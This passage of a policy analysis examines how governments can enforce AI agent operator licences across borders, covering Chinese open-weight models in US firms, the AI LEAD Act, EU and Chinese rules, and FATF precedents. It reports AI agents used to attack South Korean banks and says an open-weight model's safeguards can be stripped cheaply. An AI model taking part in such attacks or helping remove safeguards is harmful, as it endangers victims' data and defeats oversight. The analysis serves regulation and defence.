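Spending limits, logs and deployment cards all depend on a government's power to make somebody provide them. That power is much harder to use when the operator, the model's developer or both are in another country.

### What enforcement abroad requires

Suppose an operator abroad runs an AI purchasing agent that cheats British suppliers. For a British regulator to act against the operator, British law has to cover the conduct, and the operator or something it owns has to be within reach of a British court. The regulator also needs evidence, which may be on a foreign server. If the operator stays abroad, the regulator needs help from another government.

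Parliament can apply a law to anyone whose agent deals with British customers, without other countries' agreement. But courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments, though they will often enforce a private judgment for damages. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building its database from people's photos without their consent. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The crypto exchange OKX did pay its American penalty, but it wanted to enter the American market.

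Governments often take months to answer each other's requests for legal assistance, and by then a developer that deletes its customers' prompts after 30 days may have no evidence left to send. Since October 2022 British police have been able to ask American communications and cloud companies directly for data about serious crimes, but a licensing inspector asking about spending limits cannot use this route. China forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

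Stopping an agent is often easier than punishing its operator. A country that cannot collect a fine from the operator can still stop the agent if the agent's cloud host, model developer or bank is in the country's territory.

### The four combinations

The table takes the position of the American government, because the United States has both large numbers of operators and several leading developers.

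| Operator and model | Operator licence | Developer rules | Counterparty refusal | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American operator, American hosted model | Government can inspect, fine and stop the operator | Government can demand records and changes to the model | Works if the agent needs a bank or platform | Operators that hide, and harm that nobody reports |
| American operator, foreign open-weight model | Same powers over the operator | Developer may be out of reach, and nobody can recall the copies | Same | Faults in the model that the operator cannot find or correct |
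| Foreign operator, American hosted model | Binds mainly firms that want lawful access | Government can make the developer cut off the operator and hand over records | Developer can itself refuse unlicensed customers | Customers with false names, and those who switch models |
| Foreign operator, foreign model | Little effect unless the operator wants American business | Little effect unless the developer does | Only American banks, platforms and hosts can refuse | Agents that need only a network connection |

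If the pump manufacturer's American subsidiary uses an American hosted model, the government can compel everyone involved, so it can assign each duty to whoever is best placed to carry it out.

Few other countries are in this position. The manufacturer's factory in Leeds probably relies on an American model, so Britain can inspect the factory but not the developer's headquarters. Britain still has some leverage because the big American developers sell there and several have offices in London. A smaller country may have none, so an operator licence could be the only AI rule it can reliably enforce.

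### American operators with Chinese models

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid any.

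A licensing authority could inspect Airbnb's logs and restrict what its assistant may do. It would have much less power over Alibaba's model. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so an American court might be able to make the company pay a fine, but the fine would not change the copy of the model on Airbnb's servers.

Those investigators worked for two House committees, whose Republican chairmen published their findings in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They consider models harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product. Anysphere similarly built the Composer 2 model for its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and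 this became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because, as the committees acknowledge, running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. The larger worry is that a model may behave badly in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Licensing operators would not reveal such a fault either, but a licence could limit the damage by restricting the model's permissions.

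The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. This would help a licensing authority, because a business that buys an agent may not know which model the agent uses. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the proposal among twelve recommendations, along with a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work.

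A regulator that ordered operators to stop using a model would have to give some of them time to replace it. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, though it could switch away from most others almost immediately. Spending would be a poor guide to which companies to inspect. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run, so its total spending on them could have been as low as $125,000.

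### The AI LEAD Act and China's export controls

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which Senator Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, would require a foreign developer to name a permanent resident of the United States to accept legal papers before making an AI system available there. The Attorney General would publish a register of these representatives and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not named one. The bill doesn't require the representative to hold any money, so registration would make it easier for victims to sue but not necessarily to collect damages.

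If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the court could hold the deployer liable. Suppose the subsidiary's agent runs on a Chinese model, and a design fault in the model costs a supplier $50,000. The subsidiary might have to pay as if it had designed the model. It could then claim the money back from the developer, but may have no better chance of reaching it than the supplier had. With an American model, the court would dismiss the subsidiary from the case if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the subsidiary had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

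The supplier would be more likely to receive compensation, and the subsidiary would have a reason to consider where its model came from. But the subsidiary would also bear the cost of a fault it could neither see nor correct. Requiring operators of such models to carry insurance could be fairer, because an insurer could spread the cost and refuse to cover the worst models. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

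China may also restrict the supply of models. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with comments due by 15 November, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access to them through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of core technology for agents that serve China's critical infrastructure, defence and central government functions.

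These controls would have little effect on the models that American companies already use, because they exempt technology that is already public. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. Lower-risk deployments, such as those on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad, would also qualify, according to a Chinese-language account by 谢 and 黄 (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Automatic licensing for open-source releases suggests that China still wants foreigners to adopt its models. If it later steered developers towards hosted models instead, American operators would depend on a foreign company that could see their requests and cut them off.

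### Foreign operators with American models

Suppose a foreign trading company uses a model hosted by an American developer to order goods from American suppliers and never pays. The US government can't inspect the company, but it can order the developer to close the company's account and hand over any records. Anthropic voluntarily closed accounts in 2025 when it found suspected Chinese state hackers using them.

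Operator licensing could also be enforced through developers. Congress could forbid American developers to provide models for agents to any customer, American or foreign, without a licence. An honest foreign firm would then have a reason to apply. If it couldn't get a licence itself, it could use a licensed American firm as a chaperone, as foreign brokers do under Rule 15a-6.

Dishonest customers would try to get around the check. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect large numbers of answers from American models. A small operator could probably get around the check by buying access from a reseller. If the developer caught the operator, the operator could move the agent to an open-weight model, perhaps with some drop in quality, and the American government would lose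 its main point of control.

### Attacks on South Korean banks

In the autumn of 2026, a hacker or group used AI agents to attack South Korean banks and other financial firms. The country's financial regulator said the suspected attacks had affected 16 firms since the start of October and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

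The operator, the agent and the models all appear to have come from outside South Korea. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that, according to the American security firm CrowdStrike, the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese agent for testing network security, along with Anthropic's Claude Code and models that included DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Claude Code can send its requests to other companies' models, so Anthropic may not have seen what the attacker was doing.

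The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found personal details in records of the attacker's AI coding sessions and servers. The details pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, in southern China. Korean police had not confirmed this and were still considering whether a group was responsible. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case.

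ARTEX's developer responded to the publicity by ending updates and closing the source code, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). The developer denied responsibility for illegal use. Anyone who had already downloaded ARTEX could presumably keep using it.

South Korea's regulator did have power over the victims, however. By 8 October it had reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, and it planned to make chief executives and boards more accountable. These measures may well prevent some future attacks, but they place the burden on the firms instead of on whoever ran the agent.

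A register of agents would have made little difference, as at Hugging Face. Counterparty refusal is more promising when a foreign agent tries to trade, because at least one of the companies it needs for the trade is usually in the buyer's or the supplier's country.

### European and Chinese rules for foreign services

The EU's AI Act covers developers anywhere that put a model on the EU market. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if their AI system's output is used in the EU. For example, a recruitment firm in India that runs an agent to rank applicants for a manufacturer's German subsidiary would fall under the high-risk rules once those rules take effect in December 2027.

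A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting the model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Foreign providers of high-risk systems will also need a representative, but foreign deployers will not. If the Indian firm only used another company's agent, it would have no representative in the EU, though the authorities could question the German subsidiary that hired it.

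A representative makes a developer easier to contact but doesn't give the Commission access to the developer's money. Threatening to exclude a developer from the EU market is more powerful, at least against a company that earns a lot there. The threat is much weaker against a developer that publishes its model for free, because European operators can keep the copies they have.

China can block foreign services that break its rules on generative AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on content and data. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The internet regulator can have other organisations take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice can mean blocking it. The rules exclude companies that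 use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an AI agent that a Chinese factory uses for its own purchasing.

Blocking foreign agents' traffic resembles the FCC's use of gateway providers to stop foreign phone calls, but it relies on a national system for filtering the internet. Few democracies would accept such a system to catch dishonest purchasing agents, and it would miss agents that email suppliers.

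### Moving the operator, copying the model

A large developer can't easily move to another country to escape regulation, because it needs specialised staff, data centres that use hundreds of megawatts and a reliable supply of advanced chips. The pump manufacturer can't easily move its factory either. But a firm whose agents sell marketing services over the internet could set up a company abroad within days and rent new servers in an afternoon. Agent providers can also move quite quickly. Manus, which sells a general-purpose agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

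This is a good argument for regulating developers, but only until a developer releases an open-weight model. Before the release, the developer's government can demand tests or a delay. Afterwards, the developer can take down the download page, but people will still have their copies. They may also be able to remove the model's safeguards. The House committees say anyone could do this to Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which is unusually capable at hacking, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Only China could have required Zhipu to test the model before release, so other governments have to rely on rules for operators and on better defences.

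### How countries adopted crypto licences

A common international licence would make relocation less attractive. The closest precedent for how quickly governments might adopt one comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In 2018 it extended its standards to crypto firms, and it now expects countries that don't ban these firms to license or register them.

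FATF (2026) surveyed governments about their progress and also reported the results of its own assessments.

| Measure | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Require crypto firms to have a licence or registration | 95 of 130 |
| Have actually licensed or registered one | 76 of 130 |
| Licensing requirement met or mostly met the FATF's standard | 59 of 149 |
| Also cover some firms based abroad | 39 of 114 |

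The first two rows exclude governments that ban crypto firms entirely or plan to. Governments reported their own progress, and the FATF did not verify the answers, which may partly explain why the survey results are better than the assessment results. Another 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's network did not reply, and the FATF assumes they have made no progress. On that basis, only about 37% of the whole network has ever licensed or registered a crypto firm. Each jurisdiction counts equally in these figures, whether it is a tiny island or the United States, so they don't show how much of the world's crypto business is licensed. The number of countries still matters, because a firm that wants to avoid a licence needs only one country that will let it operate without one.

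The results were worse for financial services that run automatically on a blockchain, as Tornado Cash did. Of 142 jurisdictions, 44 said they applied some measures to these services, but only four required a licence or registration and two had issued one. FATF found that governments struggle to identify who controls these services. Governments would have the same trouble with an AI agent that holds its own crypto wallet and has no obvious operator.

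Governments would probably adopt an operator licence for agents even more slowly than they adopted anti-money-laundering rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with more suspicion. No international body has comparable influence over AI.

### Possible remedies

Under mutual recognition, a licence from one country would be valid in others. Without it, if the pump manufacturer's agent dealt with suppliers in 25 countries and each country charged £2,000 a year for a licence, the manufacturer would pay £50,000 a year, while a fraudster who never applied would pay nothing. A single British licence valid in all 25 countries would remove most of this cost. But operators might choose the most lenient regulator. The EU has already had this problem with crypto firms, which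 can use one member state's licence throughout the bloc. In September 2025 France's markets regulator said it might refuse to accept some licences from other member states.

Local representatives would be more useful if they had to post a bond or share liability for unpaid claims. They would then have a reason to investigate an operator before representing it. But few would take on a small, unknown firm from a poor country, even an honest one. A fair rule could exempt AI agents that only make small purchases and require a bond for those that hold customers' money.

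Governments could share incident reports without agreeing on a licence. If Korean investigators had the name of a suspicious server, they could send it to American and Chinese authorities, and each could ask the companies in its own country whether they recognised it. The reports would have to arrive before the logs disappeared, and governments would want to remove trade secrets and personal data first. A government that suspects its own intelligence service is behind an attack may not answer.

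Duties on gateways would do the most to stop an operator that refuses to cooperate. One model is the FATF's "travel rule", which makes crypto firms pass on the identities of a payment's sender and recipient. An online marketplace could similarly require each order to carry the name and licence number of the agent's operator. Of the 109 jurisdictions whose answers the FATF counted, 91 had passed travel rule legislation, but roughly half of those had yet to enforce it.

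Gateway duties would also shut out lawful foreign firms. If a platform faces a fine for admitting one bad agent and loses little by refusing a hundred good ones, it will refuse too many. A small foreign seller may have no other way to reach its customers if a large marketplace rejects its agent. Some companies block agents even without a legal duty. In November 2026 United Airlines decided to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats, according to The Record.

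Curl and Rozenshtein point out that decentralising the AI industry may make enforcement harder. Gateway duties involve the opposite trade-off. They are easiest to enforce when a few companies control access, but those companies could use security as an excuse to exclude competitors. To limit this, a government could make platforms accept any recognised licence and explain refusals, much as the AI AGENT Act would, but send appeals to an independent body. It could also order companies to block particular operators it has investigated, instead of making the companies judge every foreign customer.

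### International talks

The United States and China are discussing AI, but they have announced no agreement to license agents' operators or to enforce each other's rules against those operators. A 2001 treaty lets each country request evidence from the other in criminal cases. Either can refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty or security. China could also refuse if the conduct were not a crime there, and running an agent without an American licence probably would not be.

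谢 and 黄 report that when China announced its draft export controls, a commerce ministry spokesperson called for dialogue on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. The spokesperson also promised to make it easier to export technology for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Those exports would support training and common rules, but the announcement included nothing about joint enforcement.

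The United States has been hostile to a global AI regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. That December, the country took over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and named lighter regulation and new technology among its priorities. An international operator licence modelled on the FATF's standards therefore seems unlikely to get American support soon. Sharing incident reports would require much less agreement, since each government could keep its own rules.
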